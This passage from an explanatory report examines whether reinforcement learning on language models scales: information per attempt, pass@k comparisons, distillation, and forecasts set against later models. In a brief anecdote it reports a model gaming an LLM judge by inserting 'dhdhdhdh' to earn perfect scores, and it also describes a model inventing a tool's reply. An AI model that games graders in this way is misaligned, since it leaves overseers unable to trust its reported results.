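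The unit of measurement can also create or hide a plateau. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained agents that were not language models to play two video games. Average game scores did not rise regularly enough for the researchers to predict them at higher compute. They then compared agents in pairs, counted which one scored higher on each game level, and converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The ratings rose by about 224 points per tenfold increase in compute in one game and 241 in the other, and predictions held at up to 100 times more compute. With a gap of that size, the higher-rated agent wins about four times out of five.

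An Elo rating has no maximum, so it can keep rising after a percentage score would have reached 100%. But it counts a narrow win the same as a large one, so equal gains in Elo may not be equally valuable. The limit on percentage scores would not explain the ScaleRL plateau either, since that model stopped at about 65%. Zheng and colleagues also found irregular stretches beneath the overall trend in one of the games, and they doubt that every RL task follows a scaling law.

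Skeptics can fairly conclude from the ScaleRL results that adding compute to an unchanged recipe eventually stops improving performance. By the fitted formula, extending the longest run from 100,000 GPU-hours to a million would add less than 1.5 points. Two of the ways to raise the ceiling, larger models and longer answers, also cost money outside the RL budget. If progress depends on those, some of the gains that seem to come from RL actually come from pretraining and inference, as Ord argues.

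Developers can fairly reply that they are free to change the recipe. The precision fix took almost no extra resources and, in the early comparison, raised the ceiling by 9 points. A company that replaces its recipe, tasks or base model before each curve flattens could see steady gains over a much wider range of compute than any single run would give. Something like this may explain OpenAI's long straight line. In the standard ScaleRL run, the model went from 10% to 90% of its total gain within about one tenfold increase in compute, whereas accuracy from o1 to o3 kept rising over four tenfold increases.

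That reply depends on developers continuing to find improvements, and the published fits do not measure how quickly they find them. To measure this, a laboratory would have to publish the ceilings of its successive recipes on the same tasks, along with the resources each one required. Khatri and colleagues suggest a more modest next step, a law that covers pretraining compute, model size and RL data together. The chess study, whose largest model had 1 billion parameters, comes closest so far.

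## Comparing how much is learned from each attempt

The curves fitted to RL runs show how quickly scores rise with compute, but not why the rise takes so much compute. Skeptics attribute this to how little a model learns from each attempt. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that moving from pretraining to RL cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

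### At most one bit per attempt

The unit here is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, a score of right or wrong carries on average this many bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

An attempt graded only as a success or failure provides at most 1 bit of information on average, when the success rate is 50%. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, each failure provides almost no information because it was expected, and successes are too rare to raise the average much.

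| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Tokens per bit, 10,000-token attempts | Tokens per bit, 1,000,000-token attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 1% | 0.08 | 124,000 | 12 million |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 877,000 | 88 million |

The formula is symmetrical, so a model that already succeeds 99% of the time also gets only 0.08 bits per attempt. Ord points out that this is a problem for work that requires very high reliability, because the model may have to practice tasks it almost always gets right.

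For pretraining, Ord starts from GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000 different tokens. Someone who knows nothing about the text needs about 16 bits to identify a token, and someone who knows how common each token is needs about 11. A well-trained model can also use the preceding text, which leaves about 3 bits to learn from each token. With a 50% success rate, that is 30,000 times as much per token as RL gives when attempts are 10,000 tokens long, and 3 million times as much when they are a million tokens long. Ord's published range is therefore very approximate, and its lower end fits attempts of only a few hundred tokens.

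Ord checks the 3-bit figure against the size of GPT-4, which he puts at about 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens. If each parameter holds about 30 bits, the model has room for 3 bits per token, but that assumption is generous to pretraining. *LoRA Without Regret*, by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines (2025), cites research finding that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, which would give GPT-4 room for only 0.2 bits per token. With that figure, pretraining's lead over 10,000-token attempts is still large, but it falls from a factor of 30,000 to a factor of 2,000.

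### Why hard tasks and long tasks make it worse

Dwarkesh Patel extended the argument in an essay on the site of his Dwarkesh Podcast. Other people had concentrated on how much compute each attempt takes. He added that an attempt also carries less information when the model is weak:

bits per FLOP = attempts per FLOP × bits per attempt

His example is an untrained model completing "The sky is". In pretraining, the model gets the correct next word, "blue", and learns −log₂ p bits from it, where p is the probability it gave that word. With 100,000 equally likely tokens, that is about 16.6 bits. In RL, the model would guess a word, find out it was wrong, and guess another. Each guess provides about 0.00018 bits on average, some 92,000 times less, even though the attempt is only one token long.

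Patel also assumes that raising the success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes as much compute as raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If so, a model trained only by RL would spend most of its training at success rates where it learned almost nothing. Its updates would also be erratic, because with 16 attempts per problem and a 1% success rate, 85% of problems produce no successes, and the update from the rest depends on one or two lucky attempts.

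Readers of the Dwarkesh Podcast site found two faults in the comparison. First, Patel's chart showed RL overtaking pretraining once the success rate passed 50%, which can't be right because learning the correct answer is always at least as informative as learning whether a guess was correct. One reader worked through a case with three possible answers, which the model considers 50%, 30% and 20% likely. Revealing the correct answer gives 1.49 bits on average, and grading a guess gives 0.91. Second, and in RL's favor, scaling laws describe how errors shrink, so getting from 90% to 99% might take as much compute as getting from 0% to 90%. In that case, a model would spend much less of its training at tiny success rates than Patel supposes.

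Developers avoid most of this inefficiency by starting from a strong base model, but it returns when they move on to tasks that the model nearly always fails.

Longer tasks often have this effect, and they also spread the score over more tokens. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and one wrong step makes the attempt fail. The model completes 37% of its attempts at a 100-step task, so each attempt gives 0.95 bits of information. At a 500-step task it completes only 0.7%, so each attempt gives 0.06 bits and is five times as long. The longer task yields about 80 times less information per token.

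Ord thinks training is moving toward longer tasks. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, allowed o3 about 16 million tokens per task in one set of tests. The model succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people an hour and a half, and Ord guesses that each attempt involved about a million tokens of output. When he wrote, METR had found that the length of task models could complete was doubling every seven months, and it has since estimated a faster rate. On month-long projects, he quotes the writer Steve Newman: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress."

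Jacob objected on LessWrong that a constant handicap can't explain RL's shallow slope. That objection also doesn't apply to this version of the argument, because the handicap here grows as tasks get longer.

### One score for thousands of tokens

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, objects to how RL uses the score. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he describes a model that makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and gets three right. RL then reinforces every step of those three attempts, including the wrong turns. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". A person, he says, would review the solution and work out which parts went well.

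With enough attempts, training separates good habits from accidents. Suppose checking a result raises a model's success rate from 25% to 30%. Distinguishing that difference from luck takes roughly 1,300 attempts, half with the check and half without. This is slow, but the same attempts also provide evidence about every other habit that appears in them.

Patel worries that RL never reinforces some good habits. When a trick for a familiar type of problem and a careful general method both work, they earn the same score. The trick turns up far more often in the model's attempts, so RL keeps reinforcing it, and the general method becomes even rarer. He thinks this is why models can be world-class at programming contests and still leave obvious bugs in ordinary software. He doubts that more RL with checkable rewards will fix this by itself.

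Karpathy doesn't want developers to abandon RL. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he says the earlier approach of imitating people was much worse, and that RL can find solutions nobody would have thought to demonstrate. He expects the field to need several more advances in training methods. An April 2026 passage attributed to Karpathy on a programmer's weblog (Willison, 2026) is more optimistic about programming. It credits the "dramatic strides" there to tests that clearly pass or fail, and to the effort companies put into such valuable work.

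### Whether every bit is worth the same

Ord concedes that bits differ in value. Knowing whether it succeeded nearly always helps a model learn a task, while much of the internet, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, is worth very little. Patel adds that even when pretraining text explains how to do a job, it doesn't include the thinking that would teach a model to correct its own mistakes.

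Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models, has built a theory on this idea. He agreed with Ord's reasoning at first, but it left him unable to explain why RL often produces strong gains within as few as ten steps. His *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) relies heavily on a comparison with imitation, in which developers have a model attempt some tasks, keep the successful attempts, and train the model to reproduce them token by token. Millidge says imitation does worse than RL, even though it gives a signal at every token and should easily win if only the number of bits mattered.

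He thinks this is because most tokens in a successful attempt don't affect the result. Two correct solutions to an equation may differ in dozens of words that don't matter, and imitation trains the model to match all of them, so the irrelevant corrections outweigh the useful ones. RL trains the model only on whether the answer was right. That signal contains far fewer bits, but they all concern what the developer wants.

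Millidge repeated the argument in a conversation with Schulman and Charlie O'Neill, the head of model training at Baseten. Patel (2026) published the conversation on September 11 as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to Zhang Yaqi's *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese-language account of the conversation, Millidge gave much of the credit to mid-training, a stage before RL in which developers train the model on large amounts of synthetic reasoning. He thought it takes a model about 80% of the way to where RL ends up. If he is right, some of the gains attributed to RL's few bits came from token-by-token training. This would fit Patel's suspicion, in *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), that developers have mostly improved the range and quality of training data and made little progress in getting models to learn more from each example.

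O'Neill described RL as a series of sudden jumps. A model may go from passing a particular task 0.5% of the time to passing it 90% of the time, and averaging over dozens of tasks makes these jumps look like steady progress. One possible reason for the jumps is that the model learns faster once it starts to succeed. By the formula for H(p), an attempt carries about 0.05 bits at a 0.5% success rate but a full bit at 50%.

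Millidge calls his theory speculative, and he gives no measurements for the comparison with imitation. Schulman recalled a feeling in OpenAI's early days that predicting the next token could not lead to intelligence, because the parts that mattered were such a small share of the text that noise would swamp them. Pretraining worked anyway, which should make people cautious about Millidge's theory. Irrelevant detail may slow learning, as the theory requires, but it evidently doesn't prevent it.

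The three also described limits that skeptics would recognize. Millidge wrote that RL can move a model only a short distance from where it starts and could never teach it a language from scratch. O'Neill said that RL changes a model's parameters very little, which protects the model's general abilities but limits how much new knowledge RL can add. Schulman noted that models produce less varied output after RL and reuse the same themes and character names in their fiction.

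### A prediction from the bit count

A year earlier, Schulman and his colleagues at Thinking Machines had used the low bit count to make a prediction. If RL teaches a model so little, a small number of adjustable parameters should be enough to hold it. They tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's original table of parameters, W, unchanged and trains two much smaller tables, B and A, to correct it:

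W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor. The rank sets the size of B and A, and therefore how many parameters training can adjust.

The researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, which provided at most about 320,000 bits of information, or one per attempt. Even at rank 1, the smallest possible, LoRA had about 3 million adjustable parameters, and it reached the same peak accuracy as RL on the whole model. When the researchers instead trained models on large sets of worked examples, low-rank LoRA ran out of capacity and fell behind training the whole model.

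Schulman and colleagues also explain why the limit doesn't depend on the size of the model. The model writes the attempt itself, so only the score gives it new information about what the scoring program rewards, and a score with few possible values can carry only a few bits. They caution that this limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, the family that includes DeepSeek's. A model also trained to predict how its environment responds could learn much more from each attempt.

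The experiment supports the skeptics' arithmetic, but it also suggests that the bit count is a poor measure of progress, since so few bits were enough for a real improvement in mathematics. Even a small change may take many adjustable parameters to find. Bridgewater (2026), an investment firm with its own AI researchers, reports that RL with very few adjustable parameters often gives inferior results. Its researchers first train a model without that restriction and then compress what it learned into a few kilobytes.

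### Getting more from each attempt

Developers can also try to extract more than one bit from an attempt by giving partial credit. A score from 0 to 10 has 11 possible values, so it provides at most 3.5 bits. Marking ten steps as right or wrong provides at most 10 bits. For a 10,000-token attempt, pretraining on the same number of tokens would still provide about 3,000 times as much information. Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few bits from partial credit.

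The extra scores also have to be accurate. Karpathy says there is no obvious way to award partial credit automatically, and that a language model acting as judge is too easy to fool. He remembers one training run in which the scores suddenly became perfect because the model had started writing "dhdhdhdh" partway through its solutions and the judge gave this full marks.

A more successful approach is to have a stronger model, the teacher, assess every token. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an attempt, and the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The penalty for a token is

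log₂(student's probability) − log₂(teacher's probability)

*On-Policy Distillation* (Kevin Lu and colleagues at Thinking Machines, 2025) compares ordinary RL to playing chess without a coach and finding out only who won. In distillation, a teacher model scores every token the student generates. If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher would have given it 5%, the penalty for that token is about 3.3 bits.

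On-policy distillation can use much less compute than RL. Lu and colleagues cite results from Alibaba's Qwen team, whose small model reached 67.6% on the 2024 AIME after 17,920 GPU-hours of RL, but 74.4% after 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation. In their own experiment, they trained a model with RL, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched the RL-trained model in fewer than 10 steps, while RL had taken 70. Because distillation also worked with shorter attempts and fewer of them per step, it used 50 to 100 times less compute.

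However, the copy took little compute to train only because RL had already produced something to copy. Lu and colleagues conclude that RL spends most of its compute searching for a good strategy, which is then much easier to pass on. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that strong teachers are often unavailable when the aim is to go beyond existing models. It attributes the lack of information to the single score at the end of an attempt, not to RL as such. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, recommend using RL to discover better behavior in capable models, then teaching it to smaller ones. Developers can also combine the two methods. LMSYS (2026) describes open training software that can use a teacher's token scores alone or add them to RL rewards.

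A company that works this way needs the large amount of compute RL takes only once for each discovery, because later models can learn the same thing with much less. But the most advanced model still has to find new strategies without a better model to learn from.

### From bits to cost and capability

DeepSeek published enough figures to apply the count to a real training run. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, so its scores carried at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. Its base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 44 trillion bits at Ord's 3 bits per token. Dividing by the reported chip time gives at most 52 bits per GPU-hour for RL and about 17 million for pretraining. The pretraining figure is roughly 320,000 times the RL figure, well within Ord's range.

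Those 5.3 million bits nevertheless raised R1-Zero's AIME score by about 62 points. RL added only about one bit for every 8 million from pretraining, so if a model improved in proportion to the bits it received, RL would have made almost no difference. The bit count therefore can't predict how capable RL will make a model, or how many points the next tenfold increase in compute will add. Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference doesn't depend on the bit count, because it comes from OpenAI's charts.

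The count does give a minimum cost. If a skill requires a million bits that the base model lacks, RL with right-or-wrong scores needs at least a million attempts. At $1 per million tokens, generating the attempts costs at least $10,000 if each is 10,000 tokens long, and $1 million if each is a million tokens long. If 1% of attempts succeed, these minimums rise to about $124,000 and $12 million.

A large laboratory could afford any of these sums for one skill, but paying them for thousands of skills would be much harder, especially if each skill required far more than a million bits. Millidge expects RL to need few bits when earlier training has already brought the model close to a skill. Ord is concerned about the many skills that earlier training hasn't brought the model close to.

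## Checking whether RL adds abilities that carry over

Ord's concern about skills far from a model's earlier training raises the question of whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more consistently. Bit counts and compute curves can't show which. If RL only makes a model find solutions more often that it could already find, its gains must stop once the model reliably solves everything the base model could solve occasionally. Further progress would then have to come from pretraining or some other source of new skills.

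### Comparing many attempts before and after RL

One-attempt accuracy rises whether RL adds abilities or only makes the model produce solutions it could already find more often. Skeptics therefore compare pass@k before and after RL at large values of k. With hundreds of attempts at each problem, a base model will probably find even solutions it rarely produces. If RL had added abilities, the RL-trained model should still solve more problems than the base model.

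In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on openly available models. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against RL-trained versions that other groups had released. The tests ranged from grade-school problems to AIME, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

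The RL-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them at some point in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures, where the starting models had already had some training after pretraining.

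They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and measured it as training went on:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

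One-attempt accuracy kept rising while the range of problems the model could solve shrank. But the small training set may explain part of the shrinkage. Each step used 128 problems, so by step 450 the model had gone through the set about 29 times. After step 150, one-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, which looks like overfitting. The first 150 steps brought most of the improvement on new problems and lowered pass@256 by less than a point.

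### Why this looks like reweighting

Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls if RL improves a model on some problems but stops it from solving others. Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves one of them 20% of the time and the other 1% of the time. RL raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Pass@1 goes from 10.5% to 45%. Pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%, because the base model had a 92% chance of solving the second problem at least once in 256 attempts, and the RL-trained model never solves it.

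Yue and colleagues found signs of something like this. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. The RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those.

They also measured how natural the RL-trained model's solutions looked to the base model, using perplexity:

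perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

A perplexity of 2 means the model gave the tokens a typical probability of one half. The RL-trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the solutions the base model was most likely to write. This check covered only two AIME problems, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of solved problems.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems on the grade-school test and for 5 of 6 on AIME. Programming tests are also very hard to pass by guessing.

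Yue and colleagues' explanation is that RL can only reinforce attempts that a model makes. A Go program can learn from scratch by exploring, but there are so many possible texts that a language model needs pretraining to guide it to anything sensible. That guidance also keeps the model close to what it already knows. Unlike RL, training a Qwen model on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, made it beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried.

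Even on this interpretation, RL may still be able to improve models a lot. Yue and colleagues treated the base model's pass@256 as the most RL could achieve and compared six RL algorithms. All of them left one-attempt accuracy on new competition problems about 40 points below that limit. Closing the gap would make a model far more useful, even if none of its abilities were new.

It is also debatable whether a base model "has" an ability that shows up once in several hundred attempts, and the question matters more for long tasks. If a base model gets each step of a 30-step task right half the time, it will complete the task about once in a billion attempts. If RL raises the success rate to 99% per step, the model will complete the task 74% of the time. The base model could already do every step some of the time, but no practical number of attempts would have shown that it could finish the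 task. The tests in this dispute mostly use short problems with one answer, so they miss this kind of gain.

### Where RL widens the range

Nvidia researchers reached a more optimistic conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model for longer, on a varied set of tasks, and reported that it could then solve a wider range of problems. The improvement was mostly on tasks where the base model had solved few problems. Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own experiments.

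Cheng and colleagues (October 2026) tried to explain why the two groups disagreed. Besides the Qwen3 model whose scaling curves they fitted, they trained Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. They then sampled 1,024 answers to every test problem. The table shows scores before and after RL on mathematics alone:

| Test | Qwen3 pass@1 | Qwen3 pass@1024 | Gemma pass@1 | Gemma pass@1024 |
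|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% | 81.3% → 82.7% | 94.8% → 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% | 24.4% → 27.8% | 80.0% → 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| CodeContests | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% | 23.3% → 21.2% | 55.7% → 54.9% |
| BoxNet | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

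Most often, RL training raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had reported. The clearest exception was BoxNet, from a collection of puzzles that a program can check. On BoxNet, the RL-trained Qwen model solved as many problems in 64 attempts as the base model solved in 1,024. The RL-trained model's lead also grew between 256 and 1,024 attempts.

(Cheng and colleagues also tested GPQA-Diamond, where the Qwen base model reached 100%. That figure means little, because the questions have four options. Someone picking at random would get a given question right at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time.)

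Most of the AIME changes are too small to interpret. Qwen's drop on the 2024 test comes from two problems that the RL-trained model never solved. In 1,024 attempts, the base model had solved one of them three times and the other once. Qwen's rise on the 2025 test also comes from two problems, one of which the RL-trained model solved only once.

The programming results include a more convincing example of a lost ability. One problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the list first. A second Qwen model, trained on mathematics plus 5,000 coding problems, never solved it, because every program it wrote was too slow. But it solved a problem about switching on lamps 74 times, and the base model never did. Across 377 problems, the trained model lost the ability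 to solve 22 and gained the ability to solve 12.

Cheng and colleagues explain both kinds of change without supposing that RL creates any new strategies. In their simplified model, RL discards the strategies that training doesn't favor and keeps the rest in their original proportions:

chance of a working strategy = (base probability of strategies that work and that training favors) / (base probability of all strategies that training favors)

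Suppose a base model picks strategy A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and only C works on a new problem. If training eliminates B and keeps the ratio of A to C the same, the chance of picking C rises from 10% to 10/70, or about 14%. If training eliminates C instead, the chance drops to zero.

Small shifts of this kind can have large effects on pass@1024. A problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts has a 10% chance of counting as solved. At one success in 1,000 the chance is 64%, and at one in 100 it is nearly 100%. Across that whole range, pass@1 on the problem rises by less than one percentage point. Wider coverage on BoxNet is therefore compatible with the skeptics' view that RL only reweights what the model already has.

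Comparing the solutions directly is also inconclusive. For each of 240 questions, Cheng and colleagues took 16 answers from each Qwen model and had another language model sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, as expected if RL only reweights strategies the base model already has. But 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 RL answers used a faster search.

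The base model may be able to use a strategy that doesn't appear in any of its 16 answers. If it uses a strategy 5% of the time, that strategy will be absent from all 16 answers 44% of the time. If it uses the strategy 1% of the time, that rises to 85%. Some strategies would also look new in a second batch of 16 answers from the base model, so the 12.7% is an upper estimate of what RL added.

Developers can also deliberately introduce new strategies. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that uses pass@k to find problems at the edge of a model's ability. The model gets a teacher's guidance on those problems, and RL then makes the new reasoning reliable. Pass@1 and pass@256 both rose on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. But the teacher supplied the new reasoning, so these results are not evidence that RL discovers it alone.

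### What mathematics training does to other skills

Cheng and colleagues also tested their models on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. Training on mathematics alone improved Qwen on eight of them and Gemma on only four. The two models moved in opposite directions on eight:

| Test | Qwen3 before → after | Gemma before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
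| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| ToolUse (calling other software) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Skills can clearly carry over, since Qwen scored 12 points higher on planning after training only on mathematics. But Qwen's results alone would have been a poor guide to Gemma's planning score. Gemma also gained just 2 points on MATH500, so it had less improvement to carry over. It had already been instruction-tuned, whereas the Qwen model was a base model.

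Some of the changes probably reflect habits, not ability. In one ToolUse example, the Qwen base model made the single correct request and stopped. After RL, it made the same request, then wrote a made-up reply from the tool and repeated the request, and the grader marked it wrong. More training aimed at that habit might restore the score without teaching the model anything about tools.

Forgetting was worse when Cheng and colleagues trained the models on worked solutions instead. Qwen's scores fell on ten of the 14 other benchmarks, and Gemma's fell on all 14. Yue and colleagues found that imitation can give a model new strategies, but in these runs it damaged skills outside mathematics much more than RL did.

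### Whether variety produces generality

Amodei compares RL to the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which implies that results like these come from training on too narrow a set of tasks. In his interview with Patel, he recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern. The model was doing a rough form of linear regression, though it had never seen that exact problem. He hopes that RL on a broad set of tasks will likewise lead models to handle problems they haven't seen.

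The comparison is suggestive, but the evidence for pretraining was better. Amodei said researchers at the time measured how well a model trained on one kind of text predicted many other kinds, but he described no equivalent measurements for RL.

Cheng and colleagues' second Qwen model offers a very small test of Amodei's idea. Adding the 5,000 coding problems to the mathematics training data raised scores on eight of the 11 benchmarks outside mathematics and programming. Planning rose from 66.1 to 72.1, while instruction following fell from 59.6 to 56.7. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam, also rose from 33.1% to 46.2%. These gains are what Amodei would expect, but they come from a single pair of runs, and two kinds of task are far less variety than he has in mind.

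Patel doubts that developers can get this variety. He objected to this kind of training in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* and made a more specific argument in June 2026 in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. A task suitable for RL has to be checkable, but he thinks it must also be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of the model can attempt it at once from the same starting point.

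Patel's example is computer use. A program can easily check whether a model ordered the right item from a shop, yet he sees much slower progress there than in programming. Coding tasks run in sealed copies of the software, which developers can duplicate at will. A thousand copies of a model can't practice on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitation websites, but doing so takes a lot of labor. Patel grants other causes, including a shortage of good visual training data and the space video takes up in a model's working context. He also expects rapid progress once models can build the imitation websites themselves.

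Starting a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign can take months or years to produce a result, and nobody can replay the same election a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. To learn these skills, models must either generalize from RL on replayable tasks or learn from far fewer examples.

Patel calls it an open empirical question whether RL generalizes that well. His evidence that it doesn't is thin. Amodei had said that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones, and Patel takes this as a hint that practice on short tasks doesn't prepare a model for long tasks. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark. He also credits RL with making models competent enough to start real work, and expects later methods to let them learn from that work.

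Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes a stronger claim, that RL helps in only a few areas. Qwen's gains in planning and science after training on mathematics count against a strict version of this claim, though Gemma's lower scores on the same tests after such training suggest that these gains are unreliable.

### From small open models to frontier runs

All of these experiments are small. Yue and colleagues' 450-step run produced about 460,000 rollouts, and each of Cheng and colleagues' 200-step runs produced about 1.6 million. By January 2025, R1-Zero had been trained on 5.3 million rollouts from a much larger model, and leading laboratories have probably done much larger runs since. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more RL would let a model do things its base model can't. They suggest training for longer and using tasks in which the model acts,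 sees the result and tries again, which is close to what developers now do with simulated software.

The small experiments show that a rise in one-attempt accuracy doesn't prove that a model can solve new kinds of problems, and that RL on one subject can damage skills in another. The mechanism behind the narrowing should also operate in large models, since they too learn only from their own attempts. But the size and direction of the effect changed with the base model, the training tasks and the test, even among models of similar size, so Yue and colleagues' percentages aren't a reliable guide to frontier models.

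Frontier runs could look better for two reasons. Developers can use many more kinds of task, which reduces the repetition that may have hurt the 7-billion-parameter model. They also have the most to gain from tasks their models usually fail, and BoxNet coverage grew under those conditions.

The public evidence from a commercial model is weak on this point. Meta reported that Muse Spark's pass@16 rose during RL, but 16 attempts are too few to reveal the narrowing. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the RL-trained Qwen model still led its base at 16 attempts, by 2 points on MATH500 and 16 points on the 2024 AIME, and fell behind only with hundreds of attempts.

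## Comparing the forecasts with the models released since

The leading laboratories rarely publish controlled experiments on their largest models. But they release new models every few months, and both sides made forecasts in 2025 that a reader can now compare with those releases:

- Amodei, January 2025: models would improve unusually fast while RL was still cheap. Flat scores during 2025 would have contradicted him.
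- Epoch AI, May 2025: RL compute would soon grow only as fast as total training compute, perhaps from 2026, and progress might slow as a result. Checking the first part takes figures for RL compute, while the second should show up as a bend in capability scores.
- Ord, October and November 2025: RL would bring one or two more jumps in reasoning beyond GPT-5, and then cheap scaling would end.

Two of these forecasts are imprecise. Epoch AI didn't say how large a slowdown it had in mind, and Ord didn't say what would count as a jump.

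### Scores since GPT-5

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI gives GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, a score of 150. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports 166. That is 16 points in 13 months, or about 15 a year. (Another edition of the index has Astra at 167, which makes it about 16 a year.)

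Epoch AI puts the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI calculates its own version of the index and gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Before reasoning models arrived in 2024, the best score rose about half as fast. It rose 16 points between GPT-5 and Astra, but would have risen only 7 or 8 at the earlier pace. A large slowdown would therefore be visible, and none had appeared by September 2026.

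METR's time horizons also rose quickly, until they became too long for METR's tests to measure. A model's 50% horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours. These figures imply that the horizon doubled about every three and a half months, the same rate that *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's data, reports for models from 2024 and 2025.

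For the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only that the time horizon was at least 16 hours, and it considers measurements above that level unreliable with its current tasks. The measurements therefore stop being useful in spring 2026, when the slowdown that Epoch AI forecast might have begun.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software through which a model sees the puzzles and makes its moves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises 99.9%, a score from a second harness that manages the model's working context with features OpenAI designed, so only the 62.7% allows a fair comparison with other companies' models.

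### Slower progress on real research work

Benchmarks mostly contain tasks that a program can grade, which are also the tasks best suited to RL. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers messier work, the tasks that OpenAI's own researchers give to AI agents. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

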